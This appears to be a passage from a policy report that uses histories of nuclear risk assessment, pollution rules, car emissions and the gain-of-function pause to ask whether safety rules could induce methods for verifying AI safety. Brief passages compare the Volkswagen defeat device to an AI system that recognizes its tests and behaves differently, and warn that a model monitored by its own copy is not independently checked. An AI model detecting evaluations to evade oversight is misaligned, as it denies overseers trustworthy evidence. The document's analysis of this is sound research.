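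| All core melts | 2.1 | 11.9 |

The leak now melts the core about once in 84,000 reactor-years, compared with about once in 480,000 when the pumps fail independently. Adding a third identical pump makes almost no difference if the shared cause disables all three, whereas it would seem to make the pumps 100 times more reliable if they failed independently.

The result also depends heavily on the share of pump failures that have a common cause, which engineers rarely know well. If that share is 1%, the leak causes about three melts per million reactor-years, and if it is 20%, the leak causes about 22. A full assessment repeats the calculation for every initial malfunction the analysts can think of and adds up the results, so it omits any malfunctions they did not think of.

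Engineers cannot yet analyze a neural network from parts to whole in this way. A developer could still draw a fault tree for the safeguards around a model, such as monitoring software and access limits. But if a copy of the model did the monitoring, treating the model and its monitor as independent could be the same mistake as treating the pumps as independent.

### Early attempts

Teller's committee said in 1950 that it would stop worrying about Hanford if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million. General Electric (GE), which ran the site, tried to estimate that chance. In 1953 its statistics director proposed estimating the probability of each small malfunction in a chain leading to disaster, then combining the probabilities. The company gave up within eight months because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, and its statisticians knew as little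 about reactors as its engineers did about statistics. In 1964 GE admitted that its later efforts had not worked either.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory published WASH-740, a study which estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year, while conceding that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts the update that Congress requested in 1964. Reactors had grown larger, and the worst accident could now kill perhaps 45,000 people. To show how likely such an accident was, the AEC commissioned an estimate based on operating data, but the sparse data showed only that major accidents would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years. With 1,000 reactors, that would allow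 two a year. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement, ranged from once in 100 million reactor-years to once in 10 million billion. The staff considered these figures useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, and nuclear engineers adopted them later that decade. In 1967 Reginald Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, proposed a use for the probabilities they produced. He thought regulators chose design-basis accidents arbitrarily and wanted them to consider the whole range of possible accidents. He proposed plotting each accident's probability against the amount of radioactive iodine it would release, and requiring every accident to fall below a curve. He drew the curve so that large accidents had to be disproportionately rare, because he believed the public minded one large accident more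 than many small ones. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineering dean, suggested judging nuclear power by comparing its risks and benefits with those of other technologies.

Meanwhile, licence reviews raised questions that the deterministic method could not settle. In 1966, while reviewing large plants in Illinois and New York, experts realized that a melting core might breach the containment building. Until then, the AEC could claim that even the worst accident would not hurt the public. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that the nuclear establishment now had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was too unlikely to matter. The AEC demanded more reliable cooling systems but set no numerical standard for them.

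A second dispute concerned how often emergency shutdown would fail. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisers, estimated about once in 1,000 attempts. He allowed for a single cause disabling several parts at once, as when a manufacturing defect disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. GE put the odds of an accident in which shutdown failed when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, which it could hardly have reached without treating the failures as nearly independent. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, told his superiors that GE was using "fake probabilities". The dispute led AEC staff to write down an informal goal of one major accident per million reactor-years, and a tenth of that rate for any single kind of accident. No one could check whether a plant met the goal, because that would take generations of operating experience.

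### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1971 the AEC was under pressure from Congress, a federal court and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked for the suppressed update, and the AEC had promised a new study instead. Congress's atomic energy committee, whose own authority was under threat, also wanted a study. A 1970 law required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions, but the AEC left the worst accidents out of its assessments because it put their probability at about one in 100 million. The court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards, and the EPA pressed it to support that figure with more than judgement.

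In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a reactor safety study. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. The AEC had first imagined a $200,000 project with a few staff. It eventually employed nearly 60 people, and the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* puts the cost at $3 million over three years. Saul Levine of the AEC managed the work day to day, and the team included fault-tree specialists from outside the nuclear industry. NASA was losing confidence in fault trees at about the same time, which gave opponents of nuclear power a useful argument.

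Wellock, the NRC's historian, concludes that the AEC's leaders mainly wanted to reassure the public and bury WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, resisted estimating casualties at all, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Rasmussen won the commissioners over in May 1973 with a rough estimate that a core melt with serious health effects was a one-in-a-million event. He had done little of the fault-tree work by then, but in September he told Congress he expected a fairly favourable result.

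In its draft of August 1974, his team estimated one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years, nearly 60 times the rate that regulators had long assumed. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most of the risk, while the large pipe break that had dominated licensing contributed little. The team also concluded that most core melts would harm few people. The AEC's regulatory staff thought the accident probabilities were too pessimistic, according to a review the NRC has released. The study was commissioned largely for publicity, but it found a weakness in how the AEC judged safety, which is good evidence that the method could do more than confirm its sponsors' beliefs.

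The executive summary of the final version, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, compared nuclear accidents with plane crashes and natural disasters. Plane crashes are common enough to count, but the team had calculated the nuclear figures from limited data, and the summary did not make that difference clear. Congressman Morris Udall complained, and in 1977 the NRC appointed outside reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

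Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's methods but found its error ranges much too narrow, because the data were inadequate, some of the statistics were faulty and nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures. In the worked example, uncertainty about common-cause failures alone changed the result by a factor of seven. The reviewers also objected to how the study treated earthquakes, fires and human error. Rasmussen's team had modelled just two plants, and only at full power. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

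In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, called the peer review inadequate, and warned against uncritical use of the absolute risk figures. The agency did not reject the method, but Tom Murley, who had worked on the study and later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island and after

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators, and a maintenance error kept the backup pumps from working. A relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed. Cooling water escaped through the valve and part of the core melted, but little radiation reached the public.

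Four years before the accident, when licensing still concentrated on large pipe breaks, Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as leading dangers. They can hardly be said to have predicted the accident, because they had not described this sequence and the reactor came from a different manufacturer than the ones they had studied. Two official inquiries called for more work on accident probabilities, and one of them criticized the NRC for being slow to adopt the method. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* explains that the accident also persuaded the agency to reconsider how it handled the most severe accidents in environmental reviews.

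Levine, who by then directed the NRC's research, funded studies of earthquakes, fires and human error to fill the gaps in WASH-1400. An industry research institute also paid for work on human error, and West Germany commissioned a similar study of one of its own plants. The NRC published a *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981 and a *PRA Procedures Guide* in 1983. These covered how to do an assessment, but not how good one had to be for the NRC to rely on it.

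Plant owners made the next major advance. In 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to shut down two reactors at Indian Point, near New York City. The owners of the Zion plant near Chicago feared they would be next. Both plants also risked having to make expensive additions, including a filtered vent for the containment building. The owners jointly hired a team led by the consulting firm of B. John Garrick, who recalled the episode in *PRA-based risk management* (2014). In 1981 and 1982 the team produced full assessments that handled uncertainty, earthquakes and other outside events, and conditions at each site better than WASH-1400 had. The team concluded that the proposed additions would barely reduce the risk but that several cheap changes would help. After hearings, the plants stayed open without the additions.

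In 1988 the NRC asked operators to search every plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It strongly encouraged them to use PRA but accepted other methods. An NRC study of five plants, published in 1990, estimated core-melt rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The following year the NRC's advisory committee complained that NRC staff were using PRA inconsistently, particularly in how they treated uncertainty.

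In August 1995, the NRC adopted a policy that the use of PRA should increase in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed, and that PRA should complement deterministic rules and support defence in depth. *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process* (2018) dates the much wider use of PRA in regulation from this policy. The NRC's licensing rules require a PRA for new designs. According to Garrick, existing plants were still not required to have one in 2014, although all of them had some form of PRA.

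### Whether licensing spurred the method

Licensing gave most companies little reason to develop PRA. They could satisfy the AEC by showing that a plant would survive the listed accidents, and an estimate of its overall risk might have embarrassed them. GE was an exception. In the late 1960s it urged the AEC to replace deterministic rules with a probabilistic approach, partly because it wanted to make cooling systems more reliable instead of strengthening containment. The AEC refused to accept this substitution. Its doubts were reasonable given the quality of the early estimates, but the refusal also removed a commercial reason to improve them.

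Some of the study's questions came from licensing. Disputes over containment and emergency shutdown arose in the AEC's safety reviews and showed that officials were already relying on probabilities they could not calculate. Hanauer and Levine wanted better tools for these safety decisions. Wellock's account of the AEC's promotional motives therefore better explains why the commissioners approved the study than why the technical staff wanted it.

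Public controversy explains the timing better. The AEC had tolerated its ignorance since the 1950s and commissioned a large study only when senators, courts, another agency and antinuclear groups challenged it. Some of this pressure was legal, but environmental law put the burden on the regulator, whereas a proof-of-safety rule would put it on the developer.

Government money was necessary, since no company would pay for a national study. It was not sufficient, because the AEC had also paid for estimates in 1965 and got nothing it could use. By 1972 Rasmussen could draw on faster computers, more years of operating data and fault trees from the missile programme. The Three Mile Island accident later helped to rescue PRA. Levine had been trying to fix the study's weaknesses before the accident, so PRA would probably have survived inside the NRC without it, but with less money and fewer supporters.

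Zion and Indian Point provide the best evidence that regulatory demand can improve a method. The NRC had no rule requiring PRA, but the owners stood to lose their plants, and the deterministic safety case had not satisfied their critics. They funded the work generously, and it improved the method within about three years. However, they were paying for evidence that would keep the plants open, and the main account of the work's quality comes from Garrick, who directed it. He also reports that the industry's enthusiasm later faded. This suggests that companies will pay to improve a method when a decision they care about depends on the result, and may lose interest when it no longer does. It is weaker evidence that the same pressure could have produced the method from nothing.

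### Predictions and the operating record

According to the summary of *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979), the NRC's chairman told Congress a month before Three Mile Island that licensed American reactors had run for about 440 reactor-years and that their safety record supported the agency's approach. The chance of a core melt in that time would have been about one in 2,300 under the older one-in-a-million estimate and about one in 40 at WASH-1400's rate. The accident is therefore strong evidence against the older estimate and weak evidence against WASH-1400's.

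About 100 American reactors ran in most years after 1979, bringing the country's total to roughly 4,000 reactor-years by 2014. The Three Mile Island accident was still its only meltdown at a large commercial reactor. One accident in 4,000 reactor-years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 700 reactor-years to one in 160,000. WASH-1400's figure is well within that range, but so is a rate 20 times higher. The calculation also assumes that the risk stayed constant, although the NRC and the industry made many changes after 1979.

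The worldwide record looks less favourable. By around 2014, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years. WASH-1400's rate would predict slightly less than one core melt in that time, but five large reactors had melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Critics who accept the method but distrust its numbers can point to this gap. Defenders can reply that WASH-1400 did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design and that a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one accident makes sense for estimating how often disasters happen, but the three melts also show how a common cause can invalidate an estimate that treats each reactor separately.

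Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis group, told an NRC audience in 2015 that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The NRC was more cautious in 1984, saying that assessments typically estimated one severe accident in about 10,000 reactor-years but that there was too little data to validate such results directly. It put the uncertainty at about a factor of 10 for failures inside a plant, and at a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for earthquakes, fires and floods. Garrick argues that a more comprehensive assessment of Fukushima might have limited the damage. His argument is plausible, but it supports the method's usefulness rather than the accuracy of any earlier figure.

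Engineers have better grounds for trusting the parts of a risk assessment than its overall risk estimate. They can compare a pump's predicted failure rate with thousands of tests, and they can check whether a weakness is real without knowing exactly how often it would cause a meltdown. At one plant, an assessment showed that an earthquake could make two adjoining buildings interact and bring down the main control building. A simple structural change almost eliminated the danger. A regulator enforcing the 1-in-100,000 ceiling in *Affirmative safety* would need the overall estimate to be accurate, and no nuclear regulator has been able to confirm that accuracy from experience.

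### The two lags

Congress told the AEC to protect the public in 1954, and the AEC drafted general design criteria in 1965, so a written standard for deterministic evidence took about a decade. Handbooks described the PRA method in 1981 and 1983, but the NRC did not explain how owners could use it to justify changes to a plant's licence until 1998. Guidance on what made an assessment technically adequate followed in 2004. A written standard for PRA therefore took 44 years from 1954 if the 1998 guidance is counted as the standard, or 50 years if the 2004 guidance is.

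The NRC made PRA a general part of its work after the 1995 policy, so routine use lagged the 1954 law by a little over 40 years. Routine use came before a written standard because the NRC began relying on assessments before it had settled how to judge them. Both lags overstate how slowly the science developed in response to demand, since the 1954 law did not require probabilities. Counting from 1972, when the AEC commissioned Rasmussen's study, routine use took about 25 years and a written standard took 26 to 32.

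## Pollution rules and the economics of induced innovation

Drug approval and reactor licensing are each a single case, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from everything else that was changing. Pollution control offers far more data. Governments have imposed hundreds of pollution rules since the 1970s, many on industries with good records of research spending and patents, and economists have used those records to estimate how much innovation the rules caused. Most find that the rules caused some, but nearly all of it consisted of better ways to cut pollution that instruments could already measure, and no such instrument exists for alignment.

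### The Porter hypothesis

*Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (Porter and van der Linde, 1995) argues that well-designed pollution rules can prompt innovations that recover some of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more than all of it. Economists had long assumed that such rules must reduce a company's profits, since the company would already have made any change that paid for itself. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, first disputed this in 1991. According to the 1995 paper, managers overlook profitable changes because they have limited attention and poor information, and strict rules lead them to search for these changes. One of its examples is Raytheon, an electronics manufacturer that had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but they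 found a reusable cleaner that cost less to run and improved the boards.

Most of the paper's evidence is cases like this one. In the broadest, INFORM, an environmental research group, surveyed 29 chemical plants and found that only one of 181 changes made to reduce waste had raised net costs. Plants presumably rejected most money-losing ideas before trying them, which makes this result less impressive. The plants also cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation. Porter and van der Linde conceded that no number of cases could prove that companies can always innovate.

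Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such savings were special cases. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they cited government figures showing that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992 and got back less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde thought that figures like these left out most of the benefits of innovation. They also pointed out that forecasts of compliance costs tend to be too high. For instance, analysts had expected permits to emit sulphur dioxide to cost $300 to $600 a ton or more, but the permits were selling for $170 to $250.

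Part of the trouble was that people meant different things by the hypothesis. In 1997 Jaffe and Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, separated three versions. The weak version holds only that regulation stimulates some innovation, whether or not it is worth its cost. The narrow version holds that regulation does this when it sets a result and leaves the method to the company. The strong version holds that regulated companies often end up more profitable than before. Only the weak version matters for whether a proof-of-safety rule would lead to the science needed to comply with it, since advocates of the rule would be happy with methods that cost AI companies a great deal of money.

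### Research spending and patents

Jaffe and Palmer looked for signs of the weak version in 24 groups of American manufacturing industries, with data from the mid-1970s to 1991. They related each industry's research spending to its size, to government research funding and to what it had spent on pollution-control equipment the year before. Leaving out the other terms, their main estimate was:

log(research spending) = 0.15 × log(last year's pollution-control spending) + …

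Because both quantities are logarithms, doubling spending on pollution control goes with an increase of about 11% in research spending (2^0.15 ≈ 1.11). The estimate compares each industry with itself over time. When Jaffe and Palmer compared different industries, those that spent more on pollution control did less research, because high-technology industries tend to have less pollution to control.

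They found no effect on the number of patents. The extra research may have produced little, or the patent count may have been too coarse, since it included every patent in an industry, whatever its purpose. They also could not tell whether companies had added to their research or diverted it from other projects. High compliance costs might also reflect a clumsy response to a rule rather than the rule's strictness.

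Studies that count only environmental patents usually find an effect. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013) list eight of them in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* and conclude that the link between regulation and innovation is positive but varies in strength. They find less support for the strong version of the hypothesis. For example, a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries found that strict rules led to innovation, which helped business but not enough to cover the cost of the rules.

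The European Union's carbon market allows a more convincing test of cause and effect. It covers industrial plants that meet criteria such as a minimum size, so two similar companies may differ in whether they have to buy permits. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used these criteria to estimate that the market raised low-carbon patenting among the companies it covered by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents. It had no detectable effect on companies outside the market. They estimated that total European low-carbon patenting rose by nearly 1%, which implies that the regulated companies accounted for only about a tenth of such patents. If safety research responded in the same way, a rule would mainly stimulate work inside the AI companies, which would be a problem for a rule that depends on evidence outsiders will accept.

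More recent work still tends to support the weak version. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation had a positive effect on green innovation overall, though results varied by type of country. IMD, a business school, reports from its own data that stricter environmental policy in developed markets does not significantly increase corporate green innovation. It attributes this to the strong pressure companies there already face from competitors and customers. This finding can be reconciled with the earlier studies if additional rules have less effect where many already exist. AI developers face few binding safety rules so far, so the older evidence on the first strict rules may be the better guide.

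Hounshell, of Carnegie Mellon University, and his co-authors used patents to show that innovation in controlling nitrogen oxides from power stations did not begin in Japan, Germany or the United States until each country had stringent regulation. Popp, an economist who studied the same technologies, found that inventors responded to their own country's rules and not to foreign ones. But American inventors cited earlier foreign patents heavily, which suggests that countries that regulated later benefited from the work that early rules had prompted elsewhere.

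Regulation can also suppress innovation. French companies face much heavier labour rules once they reach 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that companies just below this threshold are less likely to innovate, presumably because success would push them over it. These companies also respond less than others, in terms of innovation, when demand for their products rises. Using a model fitted to the data, the economists estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. The loss was confined to incremental improvements, perhaps because only a large advance makes it worth crossing the threshold.

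This finding is an estimate of the side effects of labour rules. It is not a counterexample to the weak version, because those rules do not require anyone to invent anything. An AI rule that applied only above a certain size of company or model might have similar side effects on developers just below the threshold, while still increasing safety research among those above it.

### What a 90% rule rewarded

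A study of coal-fired power stations shows that the form of a rule can influence which problem inventors work on. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, usually with wet limestone. A 1977 law required most new American coal plants to fit a scrubber that removed 90% of the gas. Congress did this partly to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, who would have lost work if power companies had switched fuels. In 1990 Congress replaced the requirement with a market in emission permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could sell unused permits.

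Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, examined 180 scrubbers and the history of related patents. Of the scrubbers that plants installed under the 1977 rule, 44% removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide and only 17% removed more. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but had no measurable effect on how much they removed. Companies had no reason to pay for more removal, and some may have feared that regulators would tighten the standard if they exceeded it. After 1990, companies that removed more had permits left to sell. New patents then improved removal, and 73% of new scrubbers removed at least 95%. Raising removal from 90% to 95% halves the sulphur dioxide that escapes.

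The contrast may overstate the market's effect. After 1990 a plant could switch to low-sulphur coal instead of installing a scrubber, and more than half of the reductions in 1995 came from switching. The plants that still bought scrubbers were probably those that would gain the most from good ones. Popp controlled for the price of low-sulphur coal, but not for every other way these plants might have differed.

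Scrubber patents peaked before the market began, so the cruder rule coincided with more inventions, though less useful ones. Under a proof-of-safety rule with a fixed pass mark, AI developers would likewise have good reason to look for cheaper ways to pass and little reason to make their systems safer than the mark required. That would be fine if passing meant that a system was safe, just as 90% removal meant that 90% of the gas was gone.

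### Congress and the catalytic converter

The best-known American example of a technology-forcing rule is the Clean Air Act of 1970. It required carmakers to cut new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburnt fuel, by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same amount by 1976. Legislators had based these targets on estimates of how clean city air needed to be, and no car on sale came close to meeting them. Selling a model that failed was illegal, and a company could be fined up to $10,000 for each car. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone each deadline by a year if the companies had tried in good faith and the technology was still unavailable.

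During the debate Lee Iacocca, then a vice president of Ford, warned that the law would stop American car production after 1 January 1975 and "do irreparable damage to the U.S. economy". Porter and van der Linde cite his warning as a prime example of industry exaggeration. Iacocca was wrong about the damage, but the government never held the industry to the original deadlines.

The carmakers asked for the extra year in 1972 and sued when the EPA refused. Cars had to meet the limits for 50,000 miles of driving, and none had yet done so, so the agency had predicted from shorter tests that they could. In February 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had not shown its predictions to be reliable enough, given what a mistake would cost the economy. The agency then granted the year. Congress postponed the limits again in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and the EPA did so in 1975. In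 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides to 1 gram per mile.

| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original deadline, model year | Model year in which the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 to 1996, in stages |

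Carmakers met the limits mainly with the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe holding a ceramic honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum. On this surface, carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Even the weaker interim limits were strict enough that most 1975 models had a converter. Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because they have to lose oxygen rather than gain it. A single catalyst can do both jobs only if the engine receives air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion. In the late 1970s manufacturers achieved this with a sensor that measured oxygen in the exhaust and electronics that adjusted the fuel many times a minute. Most new American cars had such a system by the early 1980s.

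Carmakers already had a usable idea for meeting the rule. Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer, had patented catalytic converters for cars in the 1950s, but the lead in petrol ruined them, and the EPA had to require filling stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. The idea had also had no commercial success in cars for well over a decade. Drivers gain almost nothing from making their own exhaust cleaner, so few would pay for it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, a case they settled without admitting wrongdoing. They very probably would not have fitted converters to millions of cars by 1975 without the law.

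The oxygen sensor and the electronic controls are also better evidence of new methods than anything in the history of drug trials. Patents support the same conclusion, since a 2011 study found, according to Ambec and colleagues, that American emission standards led domestic carmakers to increase their patenting relative to foreign competitors. Suppliers did much of the work. The glassmaker Corning, for example, developed the ceramic honeycomb. Suppliers had a market for such parts because carmakers needed them to stay in business. This is a partial exception to the finding that Europe's carbon market stimulated innovation only in the companies it regulated.

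### California's electric cars

In 1990 California tried a more ambitious version of the same approach. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to ensure that 2% of the cars they offered for sale in the state in 1998 produced no emissions, which in practice meant battery-powered cars. The required share would rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003.

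General Motors and others built electric cars, but the batteries were heavy and expensive and gave the cars a short range. After a panel of experts concluded that good enough batteries would not be ready in time, the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. In return, the companies agreed to put a few thousand electric cars on the road as a demonstration. Later changes let them earn credit for hybrids and very clean petrol cars, and in 2003, after carmakers had won an injunction against the rule, the board rewrote it again. General Motors took back its leased electric cars and destroyed most of them. Electric cars did not reach a tenth of new sales in California until the early 2020s, nearly two decades after the original deadline.

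Lithium-ion batteries eventually made electric cars practical. Sony first sold them in 1991 for video cameras, and makers of phones and laptops paid for much of their improvement over the next 15 years. The mandate probably helped a little. It gave engineers experience with electric motors and controls, and Tesla later earned hundreds of millions of dollars by selling surplus credits to other carmakers. But it did not produce the battery that electric cars needed anywhere near the rule's schedule.

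Carmakers had similar reasons to comply with both rules, and they fought both. The outcomes differed mostly because of how much further the technology had to develop. In 1970 engineers already knew a chemical reaction that would clean exhaust, and had to make it durable and cheap enough for a car. In 1990 nobody had a battery that could compete with a tank of petrol. If Krueger is right that money cannot soon buy tests of AI safety, alignment verification is more like the battery in 1990 than the catalytic converter in 1970.

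The two regulators also responded differently to difficulty. Congress postponed its deadlines but kept pressing for most of the original cuts, and interim limits required carmakers to install some pollution controls in the meantime. California removed the intermediate steps, so carmakers had few requirements to meet until 2003.

### From the laboratory to the road

When Congress wrote both car rules, federal officials already had a way to measure exhaust, which they had been using on new cars since the 1968 model year. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, while equipment collected the exhaust and analysers measured how much of each gas it contained. Congress therefore had almost no wait for a written evidentiary standard. Engineers could also use the same equipment to check whether a new catalyst was better than earlier ones, so they could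 try many designs and keep the best. A rule about alignment would lack these advantages because AI developers have no comparable measurement of how a model will behave outside its tests.

The studies of induced innovation help little with this problem because they measure research budgets or patents for cleaner technology, and a new way to measure pollution would hardly show up in either. The history of individual rules is more informative. In 1973 the EPA found that its official method for measuring nitrogen dioxide in city air was unreliable, which weakened the case for its limits. It withdrew the method and in 1976 adopted a better one, which detects the light given off when nitric oxide reacts with ozone. When Congress created the market in sulphur permits, it required power stations to monitor their emissions continuously, because every ton now had a price. In both cases officials needed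 better readings for decisions with financial or legal consequences, and they got them largely by adopting instruments that already existed.

Measurement of car exhaust improved more slowly, and mostly after carmakers cheated. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected the laboratory test. According to the EPA, the software used signals such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, which spared parts and used less fuel or exhaust-cleaning fluid. With the controls cut back, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

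The discovery began with a small project by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The group wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean, and it paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three of them with measuring equipment on board. The engineers reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. California's regulators then ran their own tests, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars. It admitted the deception in September 2015 because officials had threatened not to approve the sale of its models for the next year.

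American regulators had already dealt with a similar case in 1998, when seven makers of diesel truck engines settled claims that their software switched to a dirtier, more fuel-efficient setting on the motorway. The settlement required them to help develop equipment for measuring emissions on the road, and West Virginia University built a mobile system as part of that work. So regulation induced better measurement, but only after officials found that manufacturers had exploited the old test. Even then, the EPA still relied mainly on laboratory tests for passenger cars.

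The engineers caught Volkswagen by taking a known type of gas analyser out of the laboratory and onto ordinary roads, where the cars could not detect that they were being measured. The engineers already knew what to measure. An AI system that recognizes its tests would be harder to catch, because no instrument exists that can measure its aims.

Europe went further than the United States in making road tests routine. It had limited car exhaust since 1970 and had laboratory evidence of emissions almost from the start. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that diesel cars that had passed the laboratory test emitted nitrogen oxides well above the legal limits on the road. Officials were already drafting a road test when the Volkswagen scandal broke, and the scandal made the test much harder for carmakers to resist. From September 2017, 47 years after the first limits, new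 models had to pass a drive on public roads with portable measuring equipment attached. Governments agreed to let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first, partly to allow for measurement error and partly to give the industry time.

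## The pause on gain-of-function research and the assessment it commissioned

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and it paid for a study to help decide whether they should resume. Drug companies and carmakers, by contrast, had to find their own evidence if they wanted to sell their products. Some people want a similar pause for AI while researchers work out how to show that a system is safe. The virus pause lasted three years and led to a thousand-page report and a review procedure, but it produced little new science about laboratory accidents.

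### The experiments and the pause

"Gain of function" refers to any modification that gives a biological agent a new or stronger ability, as the U.S. Government (2014) explained when it announced the pause. Most such work is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin for diabetics.

The controversial experiments made dangerous viruses more dangerous. H5N1, a bird flu, has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, the outcry led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research.

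The government acted after a run of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have inhaled live anthrax, the agency found that it had shipped H5N1 by mistake, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), officials that October paused new funding for studies that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily between mammals by respiratory droplets. They asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, who directed NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects, 10 of which NIH had allowed to continue as exceptions.

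Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Officials expected to finish their review in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014), but it took two years longer. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* notes that the pause was to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, which officials could write without knowing how risky the experiments were.

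Scientists' estimates of that risk differed by a factor of millions. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, used federal records, which showed about two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in high-containment laboratories. They put the chance that one such infection would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a pandemic between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory does the work. Fouchier accounted for the extra safeguards at his own laboratory and estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. No conceivable amount of experience could confirm his figure, and the same is true of General Electric's estimate for reactor shutdowns.

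### What Gryphon modelled

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a small consulting firm in Maryland, to assess the risk, reportedly for about $1.1 million. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government, set out how the firm should do the assessment. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a presentation by the study's leader (Casagrande, 2016), describes an eight-month study with three parts, covering the risk of accidents, the risk of theft or deliberate misuse, and the benefits of the research.

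The team analyzed accidents with event trees, as reactor engineers do, starting from mishaps such as a spill, a needlestick or a failed exhaust fan. It used a second set of models to estimate how far any resulting infection would spread.

A simplified example shows what researchers can establish with such models. Let *R* be the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 1 or less, an outbreak that starts with one person eventually dies out. If *R* is above 1, the chance that the outbreak takes off is about 1 − 1/*R*, assuming that the number of people each patient infects follows a geometric distribution, in which many patients infect nobody and a few infect a lot of people. Suppose a modification raises *R* from 1.2 to 2. The chance that one infected worker starts a large outbreak then rises from about 17% to 50%.

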